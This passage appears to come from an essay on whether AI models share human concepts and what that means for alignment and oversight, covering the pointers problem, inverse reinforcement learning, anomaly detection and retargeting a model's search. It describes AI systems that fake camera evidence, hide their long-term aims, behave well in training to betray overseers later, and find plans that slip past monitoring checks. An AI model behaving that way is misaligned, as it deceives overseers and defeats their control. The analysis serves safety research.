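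He presents the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also needs an old model that the programmers understand well enough to assign utilities to its states. A neural network has no such model, unless some of the concepts it learns happen to be ours.

### The pointers problem

Even the programmers' own values aren't stored as a list of states with numbers attached. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people value latent variables in their own models of the world, rather than what they observe. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, though they will never find out. They care about the friend's actual happiness rather than their own estimate of it.

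An AI that learns from people's judgements receives only their estimates of how good each outcome is. Suppose it shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People will rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they will rank a world with unreported killings as high as a peaceful one because the pictures look the same. From these rankings, the AI may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news.

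Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much. They would have to predict what each action leads to, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Watching what people choose can't show how much they care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, and most people do care about such strangers to some extent.

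Having the AI aim at the real value of the variable, instead of anyone's estimate, assumes that the variable corresponds to something real. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses this person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own, more accurate model, the goal has no meaning because that model contains no ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another model of it, a person's latent variables correspond to, if any.

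We should be able to specify goals using many human concepts. Examining one tree tells us something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have a use for the concept of a tree. Wentworth's later theorem on natural latents makes this idea precise. An AI that shares a concept with us can make predictions with its own model and still evaluate the results in our terms.

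Goals about ghosts are harder, because learning the truth doesn't settle what the person should want instead. Someone who tends graves to please the dead might stop when they no longer believe in ghosts, or might continue out of respect. Using De Blanc's *φ* would mean choosing one of these outcomes, but a good fit between predictions doesn't show which one the person would endorse.

### Directing a model's search at one of its own concepts

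If a model already has the right concept, perhaps overseers could skip the translation and make that concept the model's goal. Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes the model has developed a general-purpose search, a process that takes in a goal and looks for plans to achieve it. Overseers would find the search and the concept they want, then rewire the model so that the search takes that concept as its goal.

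A route planner has a slot for the destination, so someone can change "station" to "hospital" without changing the rest of the program. A steering vector for a concept does something weaker, because it doesn't make the model look for plans that would bring about what the concept refers to.

If the plan worked, trainers would not have to hope that rewards had given the model the goal they intended, since they could set the goal directly. But it needs several things besides a shared concept:

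- The model must contain a search that accepts different goals, and the search must be separate enough from the rest of the model for someone to change its goal.
- Interpretability tools must find both the search and the concept reliably. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) warns that a model may have concepts for the things we care about, but very fuzzy ones.
- Someone must choose a good target. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values".
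- The target may have to be written as a combination of the model's concepts, because no single one may match it.
- Overseers would probably have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search could pursue a bad goal.
- The target must keep its meaning when the model's ontology changes, which is de Blanc's problem again.

Wentworth doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, mainly because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He offers it as a baseline for judging more complicated schemes.

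Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly argued about the first requirement. One pointed out that a model able to do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Most of its work must therefore go into finding a few good plans to compare, and it may do this with shortcuts that suit only its old goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames and its rules for judging which moves are likely to win would be useless. It could still search, but much less efficiently than a program built for the new goal.

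Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, a planner can estimate the length of a route to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. He also thought that people can use the same search process for different goals. His example was a colleague who, over a couple of years, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, and decided whom to hire on trial.

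The first commenter eventually accepted that a trained model could be built this way, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks. Both sides argued from analogies with mazes, chess programs and people, so the exchange doesn't settle what large networks contain. The Stockfish and route planner examples also suggest that the answer could be a matter of degree. A search might work with a new goal but perform badly on it, which would make the model safer in some respects and less useful in others.

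### Inferring goals from behaviour

Instead of writing a goal down, designers can have an AI infer it from what a person does. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches a person's behaviour *ζ* and asks which rewards *R* would make that behaviour sensible. By Bayes' rule,

P(*R* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*) · P(*R*)

The standard method for calculating P(*ζ* | *R*) assumes that the person plans with a correct model of their surroundings. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show that this assumption can lead to badly wrong inferences when a person lacks a concept that the observer has. Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one. An observer who assumes that the person knows might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

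The researchers built mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that stand for buildings. People can walk through the lighter squares in the blocks, called "notches". A simulated walker either understands notches or treats every block as solid, and prefers either pink or yellow. The researchers had each of the four resulting kinds of walker go through three mazes. The hard case is a walker who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. This walker reaches pink in one maze but settles for yellow in the other two, where the only way to pink is through a notch.

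A simplified calculation shows how the observer goes wrong. It assumes that walkers who think they can reach both goals choose their favourite 95% of the time, and that walkers who think they can reach only one goal go to that one. The observer sees pink, yellow, yellow.

| Walker | Probability of these three choices |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, understands notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Prefers yellow, understands notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
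| Prefers pink, doesn't understand notches | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't understand notches | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

A standard observer considers only the first two rows and is 95% sure that the walker prefers yellow. An observer who starts out thinking all four rows are equally likely is 91% sure that the walker prefers pink. Each additional maze in which only a notch leads to pink would make the standard observer more confident of the wrong answer.

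Rane and colleagues found this pattern with their full models. In the hard case, the model that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong, while the model that inferred rewards and concepts jointly was right. When the walker understood notches, the two models did about equally well.

They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker preferred pink and whether it had realised that notches were passable. In the three easier cases, 98–99% of participants inferred the preference correctly. In the hard case, 70% did, which is well above chance. People's judgements about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation rests on only four points, one per kind of walker, so the correlations are much weaker evidence than the result in the hard case.

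The researchers also give a limit on how much an AI can lose by ignoring a person's concepts. For a discount rate *γ*, which says how much the future counts, the loss in total reward is at most

*γ* / (1 − *γ*)² × (largest reward) × (largest difference between the true and the imagined effects of an action)

The first factor is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99. In the worst case, the same misunderstanding can therefore cause a far larger loss when the AI plans further ahead.

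The experiment was an early and very small demonstration. The researchers knew that notches were the one thing a walker might overlook, and they built this possibility into the joint model, but a real person may lack any of countless concepts. In the hard case, the observer had the concept of a notch and went wrong because the walker did not. So an AI that shared all of our concepts would still have to work out which of them a particular person was using. For example, a surgeon who leaves a tool inside a patient does not want it there, even though the surgeon has the concept of a tool.

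### Learning from mistaken evaluators

Most training relies on people's ratings rather than on demonstrations, and evaluators can misunderstand what they see. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people rewarded it because it seemed to be grasping the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened.

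They suppose that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature has a value *R* to the person. The true worth of a piece of behaviour and the evaluator's score for it are then

worth = sum over features of (how far the feature is present) × *R*

score = sum over features of (how far the evaluator believes it is present) × *R*

Say there are two features, "grasped" and "quick". In the first video, the hand moves quickly and stops in front of the ball. The evaluator believes it made a quick grasp and gives it a score of 10. The values of the two features therefore add up to 10, but they could be 10 and 0, or 2 and 8. The evaluator believes the second video shows a slow grasp and gives it 7, so grasping must be worth 7 and quickness 3. The learner can then work out that the behaviour in the first video, which was quick but grasped nothing, was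 worth only 3.

With the first video alone, the values were ambiguous. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across everything they see to cover the combinations of features that can really occur. This condition can easily fail, for example if an evaluator never suspects a security hole in a program, because their scores then contain no information about how much they would mind one. Showing them situations in which they would notice the hole would fix this, and the theory allows simulations made for this purpose.

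The method also requires a full account of the evaluator's features and beliefs, which nobody has. Lang and Forré show that a stand-in for this account is enough if a linear translation turns its features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. For example, a model might track *a* = grasped + quick and *b* = grasped − quick. It would have neither of the human concepts, but "grasped" could be recovered as (*a* + *b*)/2. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large general-purpose model, and they compare the translation to what sparse autoencoders do.

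This requirement is weaker than requiring a shared concept, so it could hold even if a model divided the world differently from us, as long as simple combinations of its features produced ours. But the work is theoretical, and the proposal for large models is preliminary. The proposal also depends on predicting what people believe about a scene, the ability that makes the human simulator a problem for the SmartVault. Here that ability would help, because the learner would use it to interpret people's scores rather than to answer their questions.

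### Understanding a value without pursuing it

All of these methods could give an AI an excellent understanding of what people want without giving it a reason to act on it. A con artist, for example, has to understand what the victim hopes for. Similarly, an AI with very different concepts from ours might learn human concepts only to predict what people will say, and use its own to plan. If so, we can infer little about a model's goals from evidence that it represents human values.

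Wentworth's proposal is one reply, but it is only as good as the assumption that the model contains a search that overseers can redirect.

Another reply is that training should more easily attach a goal to a concept the model already has than create a new concept. This is plausible, but a model trained on human writing will also have the concept "what an evaluator would approve of", and rewards may attach the goal to that concept instead, just as labels may produce a human simulator. A shared concept makes the right goal easier to train, but trainers still need a way to distinguish that concept from related ones.

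People usually give present language models a goal by stating it in words. There is some evidence that the words pick out concepts the models use, since prompts worked better than any of the steering methods in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But that comparison could not show what a model would pursue when what looks right differs from what is right.

In a more informative test, experimenters would tell a model to keep a diamond safe and then offer it two plans, one that protects the diamond and one that only makes the camera show it. The model would have to understand the difference, and the experimenters would have to know which plan protects the diamond while the model's evaluators did not. If the model understood the difference and still chose the second plan, it would have the concept of a safe diamond but be pursuing a different goal.

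### When redrawing a boundary is a value judgement

Even if overseers tie a goal to the right concept, the model may later represent the same things in finer detail, and someone then has to decide which of them the concept covers. Arbital argues that this decision can itself be a value judgement. For example, once a diamond maximiser's model of the world includes neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, which forms the same bonds but has two fewer neutrons. The original goal doesn't determine whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

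The choice matters little for diamonds but a lot for "person". Arbital gives the example of chimpanzees, which can reason about means and ends and seem to feel empathy, but have smaller frontal cortices than ours and don't use recursive language. If an AI came to represent people as collections of brain regions and abilities, any new definition of "person" in those terms would either include or exclude chimpanzees. We could agree on every fact about their brains and still disagree about how much we should care about them.

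De Blanc's map would settle such questions without anyone noticing. If *φ* sent "chimpanzee" to "person" with probability 0.6, and otherwise to something worth nothing, a chimpanzee would have 60% of a person's utility. The 0.6 would reflect how well the old model's predictions for people fitted chimpanzees, which is a poor basis for deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

One reply is that most of the problem involves no such judgement. Arbital suggests separating the formal problem of attaching the goal to at least the clear cases, such as diamonds made of carbon-12, from the problem of reclassifying edge cases. A program might search each new version of the model for whatever fits a description of carbon, such as "binds to four similar things". When several candidates fit, the AI would ask its programmers instead of averaging over the candidates as *φ* does, especially if they would lead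 to different plans.

For this to work, the AI has to recognise edge cases and know who its programmers are. "Programmer" is also a human concept, and it has to keep its meaning when the AI's ontology changes. If the AI's instructions described programmers as made of atoms, and it came to model the world as quantum fields instead, it might not be able to identify anyone to ask. A shared concept of a person would make this much easier, because the AI could still recognise its programmers as it revised its physics.

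The AI might also influence the answer. If "diamond" meant whatever the programmers would say when asked, the AI could easily get a large amount of diamond by persuading them to count glass as diamond. Arbital suggests that the AI treat the boundary of "diamond" as a matter of historical fact, so that nothing it does in the future can change what counts. But the programmers may never have thought about carbon-14, in which case there may be no fact about what they meant.

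## How much would partial convergence help, compared with alien concepts?

People can specify a goal in human terms only if the model has the relevant concepts, or other concepts from which people can compute them. If a model had no counterpart for any human concept, overseers would lose most of their methods. With partial convergence, they would keep some of those methods, depending on which concepts the model shares and what overseers need those concepts for.

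### Wentworth's argument from alien concepts

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that AI thought is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and isn't built from the concepts people use. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guesses that this belief accounts for most of the disagreement between the two of them. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about it, with a 10–20% chance of being right. But if he accepted it, he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

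1. People build AIs that pursue goals with superhuman ability and have no need to bargain with us.
2. No faithful and robust translation carries human concepts into these AIs' ontologies, perhaps because it would be too long to fit inside the system.
3. So nobody can give the AIs human values, or get them to do what people mean by an instruction. Nobody can make them *corrigible* (accepting of correction) either, unless corrigibility is such a natural concept that even an alien mind could represent it. Interpretability finds at best weak correlations that break down in new cases.
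4. The AIs' ontologies become more alien as the AIs become more powerful.
5. Eventually one of them changes the world so much that whatever rough translation people had relied on fails, and everyone dies.

An AI that wanted to keep humans around wouldn't save us, because it would keep whatever fit its own concept of "human" and might replace us with something that needs fewer resources to maintain. Capable AIs would also foresee that their long-term aims conflict with ours and hide those aims.

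Wentworth says step 2 is oversimplified. In the version he takes more seriously, a translation exists but is long, so people would have to instil it with great precision. Some commenters doubted that this was Yudkowsky's argument. They thought he expects a smart AI to understand human values well but not care about them.

### Predicting people without human concepts

An AI without our concepts seems unlikely to become powerful in our world. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that such an AI couldn't learn from human science, because it couldn't understand our books or equations. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which might take decades, and meanwhile it might not know that people could unplug it. An AI that understood us well enough to learn our science could probably learn our values too.

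Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. People are in this model as patterns in the fields, but the AI never reasons with a concept of "person". To pass an exam, it works out which marks on the paper would cause the physical system we call the examiner to write down a high score. Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such an AI, but the example shows that an AI could predict and influence people without using their concepts.

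The example also weakens step 3. An AI that can simulate people in such detail can predict whether they would approve of a plan, so perhaps we could tell it to run a company in whatever way we would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth replied that the AI would have its own versions of "company" and "accept", which could match ours in training and differ elsewhere.

Another commenter suggested where they would differ. While an overseer is present, the AI can predict a real person's reaction. Once the AI acts alone, the overseer's reaction is hypothetical, and training hasn't determined how the AI should extrapolate to it. Suppose the AI learned to predict a philosopher's judgements by predicting the sound waves at one spot in the philosopher's office. It would predict the judgements very well while the philosopher was in the room, but not after the philosopher left.

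A critic objected that a model trained on a great deal of text would get plenty of practice at inferring opinions from simulated people, whatever ontology it used, and that someone could always be present. The first point is strong for language models, which have seen far too many speakers to rely on the sound in one room. The second is harder to accept for systems that act faster than people can follow. So alien concepts would make instruction-following unreliable when nobody is checking, but not impossible. That unreliability would be fatal only if, as in step 1, the AI is already so powerful that people could not recover from one bad extrapolation.

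The argument is more convincing about interpretability. One commenter imagined travelling back to ancient Egypt and discussing the coming harvest with the pharaoh Khufu. The traveller makes a forecast using knowledge of plant viruses and the carbon cycle but, to avoid execution, tells Khufu that the sun god Ra will provide. If Khufu could read the traveller's brain, he would find the neurons for "Ra" active, as he expected, and conclude that they thought alike, without learning anything about how the traveller made the forecast.

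Humanity's replacement is less certain than the argument suggests. Another commenter pointed out that an uploaded person would differ enormously from a biological one but could still be human in every way that matters. An AI's odd concept of "human" might likewise include beings whose lives are worth living, though nobody could count on it.

### Judging results and testing behaviour

Even if a model's concepts were completely alien, people could apply their own concepts to what it does. For example, the SmartVault's owner can open the door tomorrow and look at the diamond. This check doesn't depend on the model's ontology, but it comes too late if the harm is irreversible, and it fails if the model can fake whatever people look at.

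Testers can also observe the model in many situations. If it passes 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time in situations of that kind (since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To extend this result to other situations, we need some idea of which ones the model treats as similar. We could guess this if the model shared our concepts, but a model with alien concepts might treat two situations that look the same to us as unrelated.

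### Tiny machines

Christiano has tentatively argued that everything that matters to us eventually has effects we could recognise. If so, judging results would help a great deal.

In Christiano's example, an AI knows about tiny machines for which people have no concept. Any translation of its beliefs into human terms has to leave the machines out. The translation might show people in control of their lives when the machines could easily overpower them or were already manipulating their decisions. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but he came to think that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand.

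Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains so that people will eventually choose to make more paperclips. Each event looks random to us. But if the AI knows that the events all push in one direction, it can tell us that something is biasing our decisions towards paperclips, and we can understand that without any idea of how the machines work.

The argument has several conditions:

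- People must have AIs on their side that are about as capable as whatever is causing the trouble.
- People must be able to stay safe and think well for long enough to learn about the machines themselves. Until then, their AIs have to keep their options open.
- An AI must have worked out the long-term effect. One that looks only a few weeks ahead can't warn people about a change that takes decades. Christiano replies that an AI causing such a change on purpose must be reasoning about its long-term effects somehow, and that people need honest answers based on that reasoning.
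- The evidence must be genuine. If the machines also tamper with the cameras, a reporter that simulates human judgement will say that all is well.

Christiano also assumes that the AI's ontology can be sensibly translated into ours, although the translation loses information. His argument is therefore about concepts that the AI has and people lack. In Wentworth's alien case, human concepts such as "free to make up your own mind" have no counterpart in the AI, so it couldn't warn us that we were losing that freedom, and we might not notice on our own.

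The argument is much more useful under partial convergence, because a model can have thousands of alien concepts for *how* things happen without much harm to oversight, as long as it shares our concepts for the results we care about.

### Detecting an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposal to warn overseers when familiar behaviour has an unfamiliar cause, requires less of the model than translation does.

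The Alignment Research Center describes the task with a function *f*, such as how strongly the SmartVault's model predicts that the camera will show a diamond. On trusted examples, where the diamond really is safe, *f* varies around an average E[*f*], and an explanation accounts for this variation. For a new input *x*\*, the detector should estimate how much of *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] the same explanation accounts for. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for strange inputs instead, so it can flag an input that the model processes in its usual way and miss an ordinary input that the model processes strangely.

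Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because the diamond's atoms stay where they are. Here the original atoms are gone, so that explanation doesn't apply, even though the picture and the arrangement of atoms are both right. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains that sensor readings normally fit together because they reflect the same world, whereas after tampering they fit together because someone designed a coherent fiction.

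Such a detector might still raise too many false alarms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but no trusted example involved nanobots, so it isn't clear that the diamond stayed "for the usual reason". He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill would set off the alarm, while others at ARC expect false alarms only in more outlandish cases. Nobody has a working algorithm that could resolve this disagreement.

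The detector could also miss the worst case, in which an AI behaves well throughout training because this will help it gain power later, and then turns on its overseers. The Alignment Research Center hopes that the two behaviours have different explanations. On this account, the AI's answers in training vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. Later, the answers vary because the AI is choosing them strategically. Matolcsi objects that such an AI has always done whatever would bring it the most power, so it betrays us for the same reason it behaved well in training.

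ARC also suggests telling tampering from harmless novelty by asking what would happen if the AI carried out only part of its plan. If the AI is fighting off a thief, half a plan may lose the diamond, but every camera will show that it is gone. If the AI is faking two camera feeds, half a plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Matolcsi likes the idea but gives cases where it would fail. An AI that hired people to do the tampering might have a plan that works either completely or not at all. And if an honest AI were protecting the cameras from a thief who wanted to tamper with them, half its plan would leave half the cameras unprotected, so the AI would look guilty.

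Existing detectors are much simpler than what ARC wants. Mallen and colleagues, who made the models that err when "Bob" is in the prompt, also tried to detect those errors as anomalies in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They used only easy questions from the truthful character, Alice, as trusted examples. A new example with features *x* gets the score

distance = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

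where *μ* is the average over the trusted examples and Σ records how they vary around it. This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures a change against the usual amount of variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, another has a standard deviation of 5, and the two vary independently. A change of 3 in the first gives a distance of 3, while a change of 5 in the second gives a distance of only 1.

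Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. They suspected that detectors had been spotting the name "Alice", so they replaced the two characters with 16 truthful names and 16 error-prone ones. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the truthful names, and then had to tell the two groups apart on hard questions with names they hadn't seen. These are the best AUROCs that any detector reached on three of the tasks:

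| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Both models had learned the faulty behaviour on these tasks, so there was something to detect. The population task was unusually difficult because every easy question from the truthful characters had the answer "true" and no hard one did, so honest answers to hard questions would also have looked unusual. But Mistral's detectors worked despite the same shift. An overseer who had tested the detectors only on addition would have had no warning of the result for Llama.

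The average scores were lower, at 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, using the Mahalanobis distance on activations. For comparison, Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to look for the same errors in Mistral, where it averaged 0.642. The probe did fairly well on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but no better than chance on addition. The word "misconception" describes a wrong belief about geography reasonably well, but it is a poor description of a faulty rule of arithmetic. A detector that uses no human concept can therefore do better than one based on the wrong concept.

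The detectors were about as good at picking out the error-prone characters when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. This suggests that they responded to how the model reached its answer and not to whether the answer was wrong, as an anomaly detector should. It also means that someone has to investigate each alarm without the detector's help. To decide whether an unusual reason is a *bad* one, people need to connect it to something they understand. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

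### Which concepts would a model share?

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was milder than his statement of 2022. He expects an AI's ontology to overlap with ours to different degrees in different areas:

- The overlap should be greatest for concepts that only serve to predict the natural world. It wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons.
- It should be smaller for *affordances*, the things an agent can do with its surroundings. A different body and different tools make different distinctions useful.
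- It should be smallest for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease isn't a property of the environment, and an AI may have nothing like effort. Perhaps it would sort problems by which of seven kinds of method they yield to.

Yudkowsky regards both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective, so he thinks the AI's concepts would differ most from ours where we most need them to match. He allowed that even "easy to understand" might turn out to have a counterpart among the AI's concepts. He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether present training methods could reliably aim an AI at any chosen target, even if a fairly short translation existed between its concepts and ours.

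The best counterargument in the thread is that our minds are part of an AI's environment. An AI that has to predict people needs to learn, as plain facts about the world, what they find easy, attractive or fair. People often try to say what they would value if they thought harder, and mostly fail. An AI predicting what they say would benefit from a clear representation of what they are trying to express. One commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. The commenter saw no reason for the AI to adopt those values as its own.

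Another commenter thought that any model trained on a vast amount of English would need a good translation between its own ontology and English. This is probably right for language models, but the translation might only be good enough to predict what people will say. As with the human simulator, that may not be enough to report what the model believes.

Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" for itself as a person does, but he thought it might still have the concept for modelling people. He would also use a strong AI first for science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts. He has also come to doubt that corrigibility is a reflective concept. Yudkowsky explains corrigibility by having an AI imagine that it is building another AI, knows it might make mistakes, and must decide how it wants the other AI to behave. That description is very reflective,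 but there may be a simpler way to describe the same behaviour.

Shared concepts might also affect a model's motivations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that current AIs have to understand concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, which makes it more likely that training builds their motivations out of those concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim our ancestors directly at "inclusive genetic fitness". The essay accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, so early understanding is only a reason to think the right motivation is more likely.

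### Deception, harm and consent

Different parts of these concepts fall in different places in Yudkowsky's ordering. When one person lies to another, the speaker's beliefs and intentions are facts about the environment, and tracking them helps an AI predict court cases or office politics. But when the AI itself misleads someone, the relevant beliefs and intentions are its own. It could classify human lies as well as any judge and still have a very different category, or none, for its own equivalent of lying.

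Human and AI concepts would overlap least for the AI's own deception, which is what overseers mainly want to know about. The overlap may be larger in models trained on human writing, because they may reuse their representation of human characters when they generate their own replies. Some probes trained on role-played deception partly transfer to deception that nobody asked for, as we would expect if models reuse that representation.

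Harm is more varied. A broken leg is a matter of prediction. Losing the chance of a job is partly a matter of affordances, because it concerns what someone could otherwise have done. Whether a person's life has gone worse by their own standards depends on what they value. An AI with Yudkowsky's pattern of overlap might be excellent at preventing injuries but poor at detecting when it had taken away people's choices.

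Consent draws on all three areas. A signature on a form is easy to represent. Whether the patient could have refused is a question about affordances, and whether they understood the form is very close to Yudkowsky's example. If the AI is wrong about any of these, it can also be wrong about consent, so consent is probably harder to share than any of its parts.

### Needing every concept, or any one of them

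Suppose a judgement needs ten concepts, and the model shares each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it shares all ten is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A model that shares 90% of the needed concepts on average would therefore support the full judgement only about a third of the time.

Now suppose overseers want a warning that something is wrong, and any one of five concepts would provide it. For example, a plot to steal from a company might involve lying, secrecy, theft, forgery and threats. If the model shares each concept with probability only 0.5, again independently, it shares at least one with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97.

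| Chance of sharing each concept | Judgement that needs all ten | Warning that needs any one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | almost 0% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99.999% |
| 0.99 | 90% | almost 100% |

Going from no shared concepts to a few provides most of the benefit for warnings. Judgements that need every concept, such as whether a plan is good overall, benefit little until convergence is nearly complete. Partial convergence should therefore please someone who hopes to monitor an AI much more than someone who hopes to give it human values.

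The probabilities are invented, and independence is a strong assumption. If a model either shared all the concepts in a group or lacked them all, the judgement would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%, and the warning would be available 50% of the time instead of 97%. Yudkowsky's ordering suggests that concepts are shared or missing in groups, because reflective concepts would tend to be missing together. Overseers should therefore choose warning concepts from different areas. If they already use "the model intends to deceive", adding "the accounts don't add up" would help more than adding a second concept about intentions.

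A shared concept also works as an alarm only if someone finds it inside the model and it applies to the case at hand. Overseers who can't tell which of the five concepts the model shares would have to run detectors for all five. If each detector independently raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless plans, 9.6% of harmless plans will set off at least one.

### Searching for the best plan

A small mismatch between an AI's concept of a good outcome and ours matters far more when the AI searches for highly rated plans than when people check plans at random. Suppose 0.1% of the AI's possible plans exploit the mismatch, and the AI rates each of these above every other plan. If people check the AI's rating of one random plan, there is a 0.1% chance that the plan is one of these. But if the AI considers 1,000 independent plans and chooses the one with the highest rating, it chooses a bad plan whenever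 at least one is among them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 100 plans the risk is 9.5%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. To bring the risk for 1,000 plans down to 1%, the proportion of plans that exploit the mismatch would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. This illustrates the serious point behind step 5 of Wentworth's argument, which is that a translation can look excellent on ordinary cases and still fail when a powerful search looks for its exceptions. The point applies to slightly mismatched concepts as well as alien ones.

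The assumption that every bad plan outscores every honest one is pessimistic. If the ratings of bad plans followed the same distribution as those of honest ones, choosing the top-rated plan would be no riskier than choosing at random. Real mismatches probably lie between the two, but a search for high ratings will tend to find whatever inflates them.

Warning concepts can reduce the risk from a search. Suppose people check the AI's chosen plan using the five warning concepts, and any concept the model shares always detects a bad plan. A bad plan then gets through only if the model shares none of the five, so the overall risk falls from 63% to about 2% (0.03 × 0.63). This requires people to reject a flagged plan and stop there. If they told the AI to keep searching until it found a plan that raised no alarm, they would be selecting for plans that the checks miss. If the checks missed one bad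 plan in ten, the AI would have a 9.5% chance of finding a bad plan among the 1,000 that passes every check, and a longer search would raise that chance.

Researchers could replace these invented numbers with measured ones by taking two copies of a model with equal abilities and training one to draw certain boundaries more as people do. They could then plant the same faults in both copies, as Johnston and colleagues did with error-prone characters, and compare how many faults each oversight method finds at a fixed rate of false alarms. The faults should be of kinds that neither the detectors nor the extra training covered, because the wrong concept can easily match the right one on familiar cases. Running the comparison on randomly chosen answers, and again on the highest-rated of many, would show how much of the benefit remains when a search selects for high ratings.
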